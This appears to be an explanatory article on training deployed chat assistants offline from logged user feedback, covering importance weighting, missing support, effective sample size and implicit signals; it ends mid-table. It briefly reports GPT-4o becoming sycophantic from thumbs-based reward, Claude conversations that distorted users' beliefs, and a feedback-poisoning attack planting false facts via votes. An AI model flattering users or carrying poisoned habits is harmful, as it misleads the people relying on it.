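# Learning from logged user feedback to improve a deployed AI assistant without new exploration

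## The feedback log and the problem it poses

Each time someone sends a request to a deployed AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or a company's customer-support bot, the operator can store the request, the answer and what the person did next, whether that was pressing a thumbs-up, following a link, complaining, asking again or leaving. Learning from logged feedback means using that record afterwards to train a better model. Researchers call the general problem offline or off-policy learning, and sometimes counterfactual learning, because it depends on how users would have responded if a different model had answered.

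The log contains only the old model's answers and users' reactions to them. It therefore provides plenty of evidence about answers the old model gave often, but little or none about the different answers a better model would give. An operator could collect the missing evidence by showing some users unusual answers and recording their reactions. Many operators are unwilling to do that, so they have to work with the log they already have.

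### One row of the log

Each row of the log contains a request, the conversation before it, the answer and the feedback. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built such rows from the traffic of Meta's chatbot. Each held up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a label of 1 if the user had put a heart (a "Love" reaction) on the response and 0 if not. A 0 doesn't distinguish a user who disliked the answer from one who never reacts to anything.

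Other products collect more. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes Microsoft's customer-support assistant, which asked after its final answer whether the solution had helped. Users could reply yes or no, or decline to reply, and the system also recorded their clicks and requests for a human agent. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the rest of the conversation as feedback. Each row of its log holds the query, the answer and any later turns, of which there are none if the user leaves right after the answer.

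Two more fields matter for learning. One is the model version. Operators replace their models, so a log that spans several months mixes answers from several models. This mixture can help. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) points out that a system that always picks option A one day and option B the next leaves much the same log as a system that tosses a coin, provided that both days bring equal traffic and the same kinds of request.

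The other field is the model's probability of giving the answer. A language model writes an answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The operator therefore has this probability when the model answers and only needs to record it, but it is easy to lose. In Microsoft's assistant, hand-written rules sometimes overrode the model's choice, and Karampatziakis and colleagues found that this made it much harder to work out the correct probability of what the user finally saw.

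Privacy rules also limit the log. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user gives it a thumbs rating, even if that user has opted out of training. For users who opted out, the training log can therefore contain only the conversations they rated. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic stores the entire rated conversation for up to five years, removes its link to the user's ID, and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. Under that rule, an analyst cannot compare the conversations a person rated with those the same person left unrated.

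### The basic terms

A restaurant example illustrates the terms. A waiter recommends one dish to each table and records in a notebook whether the diners liked it.

A *policy* is a model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a request. The waiter's policy might be to recommend the fish 90% of the time and the lamb 10% of the time. The *logging policy* is the deployed model whose answers are in the log, like the waiter who kept the book. The *target policy* is the new model that the operator trains or assesses from the log, like a new waiter who studies the book before serving anyone. A *reward* is a number that represents the feedback, such as 1 for a clean plate and 0 for a plate sent back.

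The log contains feedback on the answer each user was shown, but none on the other answers the assistant could have given. This is called *bandit feedback*, after the slot machines known as "one-armed bandits", where a player learns the payout only of the machine he plays. In ordinary supervised training, by contrast, the correct answer is known, so any answer the model gives can be scored.

The *propensity* is the probability with which the logging policy gave the logged answer, which is 0.9 in a row about the fish and 0.1 in a row about the lamb. The *support* is the set of answers that had some chance of appearing, so it excludes a duck that the waiter never recommends. *Exploration* means showing users answers chosen partly at random in order to learn how users respond, as when the waiter tosses a coin between fish and lamb for a week. Under *deterministic logging*, the model always shows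 its most probable answer. The waiter would recommend the fish to everybody, so every propensity would be 1 and the book would have no entry for any other dish.

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, write a row as four items: the input x, the output y, the feedback, and the propensity p = π₀(y | x), where π₀ is the logging policy. With r for the reward, the value of any policy π is

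V(π) = the average of r(x, y) over requests x and over answers y drawn from π.

The task is to find a π with V(π) greater than V(π₀), although every logged y came from π₀.

Chat assistants often fall between exploration and deterministic logging, because they choose their wording at random and can give different answers to the same question. Although this variation wasn't introduced for learning, it leaves propensities below 1.

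### Why operators train offline

Production systems for translation, dialogue and similar tasks show their most likely output to avoid giving users inferior ones, as Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020). Randomness is also a nuisance because it makes results inconsistent. Users of Microsoft's assistant expected a repeated query to return the same results, so the engineers tied the random choice to the user's ID and the text of the query to give each user stable results.

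Microsoft's assistant explored on its users by choosing at random among plausible options, with more weight on the top-ranked option. Some rules were exempt from this randomization, such as the requirement that a user who asked for a human agent get one. The risk was tolerable for a system choosing among existing support articles and scripted dialogues, but it is harder to accept for a general assistant that people ask about their health. Training offline is also a separate decision from whether to explore. The Microsoft team trained offline from stored rows and replaced the logging policy on a schedule such as once a day, but its log contained exploration, which made the problem easier than training from a log without it.

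Operators also want to test an update before releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks for a new ChatGPT model: automated evaluations, hands-on trials by experts, safety tests and a small live test, in which some users get the new model and the operator compares the results. A model that changed with every conversation couldn't be tested this way, because it would change before the checks were finished. The checks are fallible, and OpenAI published the page because an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 got through them and turned out to flatter users. But because the update was a separate version, OpenAI could restore the previous one, which it did in about a day.

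Users can also abuse the feedback deliberately. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from the people it talked to. Within 24 hours pranksters had fed it offensive conversations and it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down (Fortune, 2016). *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated a subtler attack, in which one ordinary user, using only prompts and up and down votes, could plant false facts or insecure coding habits in a model trained on those votes, changing it for everyone. Training offline doesn't prevent this, but the delay gives the operator a chance to look for poisoned votes first.

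Some companies work with a much shorter delay. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the makers of the Cursor code editor turn users' responses into rewards and release a new version of their coding model as often as every five hours. They want the data to come from almost the same model they are training, which avoids most of the mismatch between an old log and a new model. They still test each version before release, and the method needs enough traffic to supply billions of tokens per cycle.

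### Exploring on users and sampling in training

An operator who refuses to experiment on users can still have the model generate as many new answers as the computing budget allows, as long as no user reads them. Much of the training behind current assistants uses such answers. OpenAI describes the usual loop as giving the model a prompt, letting it write responses, scoring them, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Han and colleagues did this with four candidate responses to a prompt, using the best-scoring one to update the model.

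Users don't see the drafts sampled during training, so something else has to judge them. In Meta's case, one of the judges was a reward model, trained on the log to predict the feedback an answer would receive. Its score for a draft is a prediction based on other answers that users did see. Sampling in training therefore gives the new model a wider range of answers to learn from, but adds no information about how users receive those answers.

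A live test does show users new answers, and it randomly assigns users to models. But the operator runs it on a finished candidate to decide whether to release it, not to collect reactions to answers chosen for their novelty.

### From advertising to chat assistants

The question arose in online advertising. A search engine shows an ad and learns whether the user clicked on it, but not whether the user would have clicked on a different one. Engineers constantly want to know what a changed system would have earned, but live tests are slow. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) estimate that a typical test takes a couple of months, in addition to the work of fully building the change.

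Bottou and colleagues' data from the Bing search engine also show how far a log can mislead. Users clicked on the second ad of a page more often when the system rated the first ad as attractive (7.5%) than when it did not (6.2%). But the relation reversed when the researchers divided the pages by the system's rating of the second ad. Where that rating was low, users clicked on the second ad 4.8% of the time when the first ad was rated attractive and 5.1% when it was not. Where it was high, the rates were 15.6% and 18.1%. The likely explanation is that people who wanted to buy something triggered attractive ads and also clicked more on everything.

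The problem also arose in machine translation, where it is harder because the system generates text instead of picking from a list, as an ad server does. A translation system with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and outputs of 100 tokens has 30,000¹⁰⁰ possible outputs, and commercial systems logged only the most probable one. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) argued in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* that learning was still possible. They conjectured that the variety of source sentences could make up for the lack of variety in translations. The idea has some merit, because different translations share words and a reward for one carries some information about others. In simulations that computed feedback from reference translations instead of collecting it from people, they gained up to 2 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

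Chat assistants have revived the question, partly because developers need the data. Wang and colleagues point to a shortage of high-quality training text, and Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators working from guidelines do not represent the product's users. Chat feedback is cruder than search feedback because a click picks out one result from a page, while a chat user judges a long answer as a whole, if at all. Requests for ratings can be disruptive, so *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for feedback in users' replies instead. Training on the content of those replies improved results on a benchmark of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions.

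### Two answer styles and three gaps

Suppose a support assistant can answer in a short style, which 60% of users would approve, or a long style, which 80% would approve. The operator knows neither figure. The deployed model uses the short style 99% of the time, whatever the request. Suppose also, for the moment, that every user says whether they approve of the answer.

After 10,000 requests, the log holds about 9,900 short answers with 5,940 approvals, and 100 long answers with 80 approvals. The deployed model earns 60.2% approval, and a model that always answered long would earn 80%. An analyst can see this difference by comparing the approval rates of the two styles, but will miss it by training a model to imitate approved answers. Nearly 99% of the approved answers are short, mostly because the deployed model chose that style far more often.

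Now suppose the deployed model always gives short answers. The log holds 10,000 short answers, about 6,000 of them approved, and no long ones, so it would look the same if only 20% of users approved of long answers. More data of this kind can't solve the problem of *answers never shown*. Swaminathan and Joachims note that under deterministic logging it is easy to construct cases where learning falls short however large the log grows. Rarely shown answers cause a milder version of this problem. Strehl and colleagues imagine one option shown a million times and another shown a hundred times. A model fitted to predict rewards will be accurate about the common option at the expense of the rare one, and a policy built on that model may then choose the rare option because of a bad prediction.

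Many *users never rate*, so the log lacks many of the verdicts assumed above. If one user in a hundred rates, the 100 long answers yield about one rating, which is too few to compare them with the short ones. At Meta, about one message in a thousand received a heart. The people who rate may also differ from those who don't. If pleased readers of long answers tend to leave without rating while pleased readers of short ones press thumbs-up, the ratings can make short answers look better even when readers prefer long ones. The interface also contributes to the problem. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026), a study with eBay, found that companies' feedback tools were often hard to discover and unclear in their wording.

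A full set of ratings would still leave the problem of *ratings that do not measure quality*. Long answers may get their extra 20 points because they look thorough, even if they solve the user's problem no more often than short ones. Training a model to give long answers would then raise approval but waste people's time. Something similar seems to have happened with GPT-4o. The update that made it more flattering added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI concluded that such feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift, though the update included other changes too. Meta's reward model also sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores, because users seldom react warmly to a refusal. Han and colleagues tried filtering such cases out of the training data, but saw little improvement and relied on a separate safety score to offset the problem.

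## What the log can reveal about answers the model rarely gave

In the support assistant example, users preferred the long answers that the assistant rarely gave. An analyst can correct for this imbalance by giving each long answer more weight, in proportion to its rarity. The correction is right on average if the assistant chose between long and short answers at random for every kind of request and the operator recorded the odds, but chat logs only partly meet these conditions.

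### Weighting by rarity

Suppose the assistant picks the long style at random for 5% of requests. After 1,000 requests, the log holds 50 long answers, 40 of them approved. To estimate the approval rate of a target policy that always gives long answers, the analyst weights each row by the target policy's probability of giving the logged answer, divided by that answer's propensity. A short answer gets a weight of 0/0.95 = 0. A long answer gets 1/0.05 = 20, because it represents 20 requests, only one of which, on average, received a long answer. The estimated approval rate is 40 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.80.

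This is *importance weighting*. In the notation introduced earlier, and with rewards in place of the losses that Swaminathan and Joachims use, the estimate from n rows is

V̂(π) = (1/n) × the sum over all rows of r × π(y | x) / p.

The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the logging would equal the true value. For a single request x, an answer y enters the log with probability π₀(y | x), and when it does, it contributes r × π(y | x) / π₀(y | x). Multiplying the two cancels π₀ and leaves r × π(y | x), which is what y contributes to V(π). Adding this up over all answers gives the target policy's true value for that request. This requires a correct propensity for every row and a positive one for every answer the target policy might give, but no assumptions about what makes an answer good.

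The weighted estimate is right on average but imprecise. Its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 0.12, compared with 0.013 if the operator had shown long answers to all 1,000 users. A direct trial on about ten users would have been as precise as the weighted estimate. Part of the noise comes from chance variation in the number of long answers in the log. If there had been 65 instead of 50, with the same 80% approval, the estimate would have been 1.04, which is impossible for an approval rate. Reweighting, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, removes this part of the noise and lowers the standard error to about 0.06.

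### Answers the model never gave

If the assistant never answers long, every row gets a weight of 0 and the formula returns 0 whatever users would think of long answers, so the result is not a real estimate. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows that, in general, the estimate leaves out any reward the target policy would earn from answers the logged assistant never gives, in effect treating that reward as 0.

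The formula gives unseen answers a score of 0, and the damage this does depends on the reward scale. If approval counts as 1 and everything else as 0, the formula treats unseen answers as failures, which is at least cautious. But if a thumbs-down counts as −1 and everything else as 0, unseen answers tie with the best ones, and a model can get a perfect score by giving none of the answers in the log. Swaminathan and Joachims describe this degenerate solution and advise shifting the feedback so that the worst outcome scores 0. Sachdeva and colleagues saw the effect in simulated logs, where changing the reward range from 0 to 1 to between −1 and 0 badly hurt plain importance weighting.

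The researchers also compared three remedies, using an image-labelling dataset and a credit-card dataset converted into bandit logs. The first prevents the new model from giving any answer the old one could not have given. This removes the bias but performed poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best answer. The second fills the gaps in the log with predicted rewards, which worked well until the researchers weakened the predictor by hiding some of its inputs. The third limits the total probability that the new model can assign to unsupported answers, and it remained effective across the tests. These problems had short lists of possible answers, so the remedies may not rank the same way for free text.

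Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008) proved in *Exploration Scavenging* that overall support is not enough, even when a log has plenty of short answers and plenty of long ones. Their proof needs only two kinds of request and two possible answers. Suppose half the requests are simple questions and half are troubleshooting requests. The old model always gives short answers to simple questions and long answers to troubleshooting requests, so each style fills half the log. Suppose also that there are two possible worlds whose users differ as follows, where 1 means approval and the entries in bold are the ones that reach the log.

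| Request | World A: short | World A: long | World B: short | World B: long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | **0** | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| Troubleshooting | 0 | **1** | 1 | **1** |

The bold entries are the same in both worlds, so the two logs are indistinguishable at any size. A new model that does the reverse, giving long answers to simple questions and short answers to troubleshooting requests, scores 0 on both kinds of request in world A and 1 on both in world B, so its value is 0 in world A and 1 in world B. No analysis of the log can determine which world the operator is in, so none can be guaranteed to estimate the new model's value correctly.

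The analyst can get around the theorem only by making an assumption that the log cannot confirm, such as that long answers are about equally good for every request. Every method for learning from a log without exploration depends on such an assumption, whether or not it is stated.

Langford and colleagues also proved that if the choice of answer doesn't depend on the request, an analyst can estimate a new policy's value even when the choice involved no randomness. For example, the analyst could use the log of an assistant that strictly alternated between short and long answers, provided each style appeared often enough.

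### Variation nobody planned

A log can contain useful variation even if the operator never deliberately explored. This variation usually comes from random sampling of words, changes of model version, or similar wording that recurs across different requests.

#### Random sampling of words

When a chat assistant samples its tokens, a setting called the *temperature* (T) controls how random the sampling is. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales. At T = 1 it uses the model's own probabilities. Lower values favour the likely tokens, and near zero the logging becomes deterministic. The propensity to record is therefore the probability under the sampler, which can differ from the model's own.

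Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one, which is called *truncated sampling*. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines the common rules. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps any token that is at least a set fraction as probable as the most probable one. Suppose five tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. Top-p with p = 0.95 keeps the first three and rescales them to about 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. The other two now have probability zero, and so does every answer that continues with either of them at that point.

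The software may still record 0.60 for the first token. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) point out in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* that vLLM, which many operators use to serve language models, returns probabilities from before truncation by default. The error per token is small but compounds. If the sampler keeps 99% of the probability at each step, the recorded propensity of a 200-token answer is too low by a factor of more than 7, and its weight is too high by the same factor.

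Correct propensities don't recover the discarded tokens either. While the old and new models are still identical, the exact weight is the same for every token the sampler kept at a given position, so it can shrink a training update but not change its direction. In the same paper's experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, such weights left 98% of the distortion from truncation, whereas restricting the new model to the same tokens removed nearly all of it. Those experiments trained on fresh answers to mathematics problems, but the same arithmetic applies to a user log. To apply this restriction later, an operator has to store which tokens the sampler kept, or enough settings to work that out.

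Even a perfect record of how the model sampled its answers may reveal little of interest, because the answers may differ only in wording. For example, a model can state the same refund policy in many ways without ever offering the customer an alternative.

#### Changes of model version

Strehl and colleagues formalize their comparison between changing versions and a coin toss by giving each answer a single propensity, which is its average probability across the versions, weighted by traffic. If March's version never gave long answers, April's gave them 10% of the time, and both handled the same number of requests, the propensity of a long answer across the whole log is 5%. This works even if each version is deterministic and chooses its answer according to the request. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy* (2020) considers versions that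 can give different sets of answers, such as a first that can give answers 1, 2 and 3 and a second that can give 1, 2 and 4. All four answers have a nonzero propensity only in the combined log.

An operator can easily break the condition that the requests stay alike by giving the new version to paying customers first. The analyst then can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the customers. The versions must also not depend on the data that the analyst later uses to evaluate a policy. An operator who trains April's model on March's log and then evaluates a third model on both months breaks this rule, and Strehl and colleagues left that case open.

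The paper gives an example of how the method goes wrong. One advertisement runs on the first day until its budget is spent, and another replaces it on the second. Over both days, each has an estimated propensity of one half. But the second advertisement was certain to appear on the second day, so an evaluation on that day's data divides rewards by one half instead of one, which doubles the old system's value. The same evaluation would give a score of 0 to a policy that always chose the first advertisement, even if that advertisement were better. An assistant's log has the same flaw if a help article existed only in April.

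When nobody has recorded the propensities, Strehl and colleagues estimate them from how often each answer appeared, and they set a minimum estimate to keep the weights from becoming too large. This minimum tends to make the method underestimate the value of rare answers. They tried it on about a month of advertising data, training on 35 million page views and testing on 19 million later ones. The learned policy had an estimated click rate of 1.93%, against 1.54% for picking at random among advertisements that had already appeared on the page. A model that predicted clicks and could pick any advertisement had an estimated rate of 0, though on a much smaller test. The existing system's actual rate was 2.13%. Because the estimates tend to be low, the learned policy may have matched or beaten the existing system, but these results don't show that it did.

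#### Wording that recurs across requests

Lawrence and colleagues call the last kind of variation implicit exploration. Even a deterministic translation system renders the same word differently in different sentences, so a whole log contains several renderings of it. In their simulations, learning from a deterministic log gained about 2 BLEU, close to the 2.09 gained from a log with random sampling on the same texts.

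This works only if a phrase that earns good feedback in one context also deserves it in others. That condition fails in the example of the two worlds, where the old model's choice of style and the value of that style both depended on the request. The simulations also tested the idea under favorable conditions. Because BLEU measures overlap, a phrase that raises the score of one sentence tends to raise the scores of others. The translation systems also had only 12 or 14 adjustable features, which need far less variation to set than the billions of parameters in a language model.

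### How much of the log still counts

Unequal weights waste data. *Effective sample size* measures the waste as the number of equally weighted rows that would be about as informative. Karampatziakis and colleagues, who used it to monitor Microsoft's support assistant, compute it as

nₑ = (the sum of the weights)² / (the sum of the squared weights).

In the running example, the effective sample size is (50 × 20)² / (50 × 20²) = 50, so a log of 1,000 rows is equivalent to 50 rows when the target policy always answers long. In a worse case from the Microsoft team, an assistant has 20 options, shows its top-ranked option 90% of the time and otherwise picks among all 20 with equal probability. Each of the other 19 options then has a propensity of 0.005. If a new policy agrees with the old one on half the requests and picks an arbitrary option on the rest, the disagreements have weights of 200,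 and the effective sample size is 1% of the log.

The team found that penalising the new policy during training for departing from the old one could raise the effective sample size fivefold, with little effect on the average reward. The drawback is that the new model stays close to the old one.

Effective sample size can also be misleading. Suppose the log contains only short answers and the target gives long answers half the time. Every row has a weight of 0.5, so the effective sample size equals the full size of the log, even though half of what the target would do is missing from it. The mean weight reveals this gap. Sachdeva and colleagues proved that, on average, the mean weight and the probability that the target puts on unsupported answers add up to 1. Here the mean weight is 0.5, so half of the target's answers have no support.

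### Why the weights fail for long answers

The running example had two possible answers, but a chat log contains whole texts, most of which occur only once. Each token in a text has a ratio, which is its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one, and the text's weight is the product of these ratios. If the new model makes every token of a 200-token answer 5% more likely, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If it makes every token 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. Small differences between the models on each token can therefore produce weights that differ by a factor of nearly 500 million.

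In practice some ratios are above 1 and others below, so they partly cancel. For a rough estimate, suppose the logarithms of the ratios are independent and follow a bell curve. If a typical ratio is off by 5%, about 61% of a log of 200-token answers remains effective. This falls to 14% if a typical ratio is off by 10%, and to 0.03% if it is off by 20%. For 1,000-token answers with a typical ratio off by 10%, it is 0.005%. *VESPO* (2026) describes this effect as variance that grows exponentially with answer length, and *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) concludes that the exact whole-answer correction is usually unworkable.

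A common workaround is to weight each token by its own ratio instead of the product, as *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) notes. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that this is reasonable only while the two models are almost the same, because it in effect replaces the product with 1 plus the sum of the logarithms of the ratios. If every token is 0.05% more likely, this approximation gives 1.10, close to the exact weight of 1.105. At 5%, it gives about 11, while the exact weight is 17,000. Training with per-token weights can become unstable or collapse once the models differ more, according to *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026).

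*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) objects to token weights because the reward applies to the whole answer, so the correction should too. Its method keeps the weight manageable by taking the geometric mean of the ratios, a kind of average per token. But as *VESPO* points out, this introduces a bias that depends on length. An answer whose tokens are all 5% more likely gets a weight of 1.05 at any length, while the exact weight is 2.7 for 20 tokens and 17,000 for 200.

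All these methods come from training in which a model learns from answers logged by a slightly earlier version of itself. A user log may be months old, and the operator may want the new model to differ a good deal from the one that produced it. The approximations are then less accurate because the two models' answers differ more.

An analyst can avoid the product by grouping answers by style instead of using their exact text, as the running example does when it treats "long" as a single answer. The weights then stay small because the propensity is the probability of the style. But this assumes that the new model's long answers are as good as the old model's. If the new model writes a different kind of long answer, feedback on the old ones provides little evidence of their quality.

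### Limiting or dropping the weights

*Clipping* replaces any weight above a chosen maximum M with M. In the running example, a maximum of 10 halves the weight of each long answer. The standard error falls from 0.12 to 0.06, but the estimate also falls, from 0.80 to 0.40, which is far too low. An analyst using it would wrongly conclude that long answers do worse than short ones. Swaminathan and Joachims suggest setting M near the ratio of the largest propensity to the smallest. That ratio is 19 for this log, so clipping there would hardly change the estimate.

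They add a second safeguard because training amounts to a search through a huge number of candidate models. Some candidates will look good only because a few heavily weighted rows happened to have good feedback, and a search for the highest estimate tends to find exactly those. So they subtract a penalty for uncertainty:

score = clipped estimate − λ × standard error,

where λ sets the degree of caution. Suppose one candidate has an estimate of 0.65 with a standard error of 0.02, and another has 0.80 with 0.12. With λ = 1 the second wins, by 0.68 to 0.63. With λ = 2 the first wins, by 0.61 to 0.56. The penalty guards against lucky flukes, but it also favours candidates close to the old model, because those are the ones the log measures well. And if λ is too large, a model that avoids every logged answer gets the best score.

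Recent experiments suggest that dropping the importance weights can work better. Song and colleagues had a model answer a question, read a written critique and answer again, then trained it to give the improved answer on the first try. Importance weighting would be the textbook correction, because the model had read the critique before writing the second answer. On logic puzzles and competition mathematics, the weights made training unstable even with clipping, and training without them reached higher accuracy. The experiments didn't test old logs of human feedback, since a large language model wrote the critiques and the model being trained generated new answers during training.

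Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, reached a similar conclusion using recommendation datasets with 60,000 to a million items to choose from. His preferred objectives maximise the logarithm of the new model's probability for each logged choice, multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward and sometimes on the propensity. They beat importance-weighted objectives on all three datasets. He attributes this to easier optimisation, since the importance-weighted objectives had flat stretches where training stalled, and small changes in batch size or learning rate could ruin training.

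The running example shows a drawback of these simpler objectives. In Aouali's simplest version, the factor is the reward, and the policy that maximizes the objective chooses each answer in proportion to its reward times its old probability. That product is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 for short answers and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for long ones. The new model would therefore answer long 6.6% of the time, up from 5%, although always answering long would earn the most reward. Dividing the reward by the propensity raises the share of long answers to 57%. Neither version estimates how well the new model would do in use or gives information about answers outside the support.

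### What to record and check before training

Each row of the log should record the model version, any rule that overrode the model, the model's full input (including hidden instructions and retrieved documents), the temperature and truncation settings, and the probability of each token under the actual sampler. Recomputing the probabilities later with training software is a poor substitute, because the results can differ from those of the software that generated the answer. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the two sets of probabilities agreed closely at the start of training and diverged as the model grew more confident.

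Karampatziakis and colleagues advise keeping this record separate from ordinary diagnostic logs, where another team may change a field without realising that a model's training depends on it. They had a similar problem when an ID from another system, which their assistant used to seed its random choices, began to arrive empty for a large share of the traffic. The recorded propensities no longer described what the assistant did, and offline estimates stopped matching live results. The team now runs statistical tests to catch such faults.

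Before training, an analyst can run a few checks on the log, and the running example shows what to expect.

| Check | Result in the example | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the probabilities of some logged answers with the stored model version | Close to the recorded values | Wrong version, missing context or unrecorded truncation |
| Average weight for the intended new model | 50 × 20 / 1,000 = 1 | Unsupported answers, wrong propensities or too few rows |
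| Effective sample size | 50 of 1,000 rows | The estimate depends on a handful of rows |
| Both styles present within each kind of request | Yes, since the choice ignored the request | The situation in the 2008 theorem |

An average weight far from 1 needs investigating, because it can have causes other than missing support. If the assistant was meant to give long answers 5% of the time but a faulty seed cut that to 2%, the log would hold about 20 long answers and the average weight would be 0.4, even though nothing was wrong with the support. When the answers are whole texts, the average is usually too low because a log of any realistic size is unlikely to contain the rare, enormous weights that would bring it up to 1. In that case, every answer may have support in theory, but the log is still too small to evaluate the new model by importance weighting.

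The checks also count rows where the user left no feedback, so where few users rate answers, the log holds much less evidence than the checks suggest.

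## Turning ratings, clicks and replies into a training signal

Few users rate answers, so operators also look for approval or disapproval in what people do next, such as copying the answer, asking again or writing "no, that's wrong". To train on these signals, operators have to turn each one into a reward for a particular answer, even though most of the signals are ambiguous.

### What each signal measures

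Three collections of conversations show roughly how often the signals occur. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 2.8 million replies from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in 2022. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,000 sessions with a widely used Chinese assistant. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) annotated 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 models.

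| Signal | What it suggests | How often it occurs | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or stars | The user liked or disliked the answer on reading it | Thumbs on about 4.5% of BlenderBot 3 replies; 65 dislikes in the 40,000 Chinese sessions | People can like an answer that is wrong or bad for them |
| Reactions, such as a heart | The answer pleased the user | About one message in a thousand at Meta | A correct but dry answer earns none |
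| Choice between two answers | The user prefers one of them | Only when the product shows two | Both may be bad, or nearly the same |
| Copying, sharing or accepting | The user had a use for the answer | Depends on the task | People also share answers to complain about them |
| Regenerating or asking again | The answer fell short | 15,110 repeated or rephrased requests in the Chinese sessions | The user may only want another version |
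| Leaving | The user gave up | Every conversation ends | The user may have what they came for |
| The next message | Whatever the user writes about the answer | Feedback in 77 of the 223 conversations | A new request can look like a complaint |

An operator who has ruled out exploration can't add choices between two answers, because they require showing users a second answer.

Thumbs are the most direct signal, but a thumbs-up is weak evidence of quality. Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge a sample of BlenderBot's replies. The crowdworkers rated 90% of the liked replies as good, but also 82% of the replies that nobody had rated. A thumbs-down was more informative, although the crowdworkers still rated roughly half of the disliked replies as good. They approved of 38% of the replies that users had marked "off topic" and 71% of those disliked for "other" reasons. The crowdworkers may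 sometimes have been wrong, since they hadn't asked the question and could miss what the user wanted.

A sincere thumbs-up still records only how the user felt at that moment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming that someone was persecuting them or by scripting their romantic messages word for word. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it.

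Behaviour provides far more data, but the same act can have opposite meanings, most clearly when a user leaves. Leaving after a first answer could mean that the user was satisfied or gave up, but leaving after a poor reply to a complaint probably means they gave up. Hong and colleagues sampled 2,000 complaints and found that over 83% of the conversations ended straight after such a reply. Copying becomes more informative if the product also records edits. In their overview of offline learning, Kreutzer and colleagues suggest treating text that users copy or share unchanged as a positive signal and corrections as a negative one.

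The timing of replies can help too. Hong and colleagues count an answer as skimmed if the user's next message came within 30 seconds and took less than 0.15 seconds per character of the answer. For a 100-character answer, that means a reply in under 15 seconds. They set these limits by studying what users did just before pressing dislike, so the rule reflects any unusual habits of people who press dislike.

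Some systems combine several signals. *TRACE* (2026) describes a detector that uses a language model to search an AI agent's conversations for thumbs-down ratings, tool errors, abandonment, repetition, attempts to repair a misunderstanding and negative sentiment. The detector decides whether the user was dissatisfied and passes suspect conversations on for diagnosis. A false alarm does little harm in that use, but in training it would penalise a good answer. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) also recommends combining signals, and warns that even small interface changes can alter the amount and type of implicit feedback people give. An operator should therefore log the interface version, so that the effect of moving the copy button, for example, isn't mistaken for a change in the quality of the answers.

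### An early test on BlenderBot

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a chatbot's replies are selected for such signals. They labelled each of 3.1 million BlenderBot replies as good or bad by applying a simple rule to the user's next message, then trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation and the reply. For each new reply, the chatbot generated 20 candidates and the classifier picked the one with the highest score. Crowdworkers compared the selected replies with the original chatbot's, and a language model checked both for undesirable behaviour.

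| Rule for a good reply | Comparisons won minus lost, in points | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| The user wrote back | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user wrote at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| The user wrote at least 5 words, not negative in tone | +8.5 | 13% | 6% |
| The user wrote at least 5 words and sounded joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

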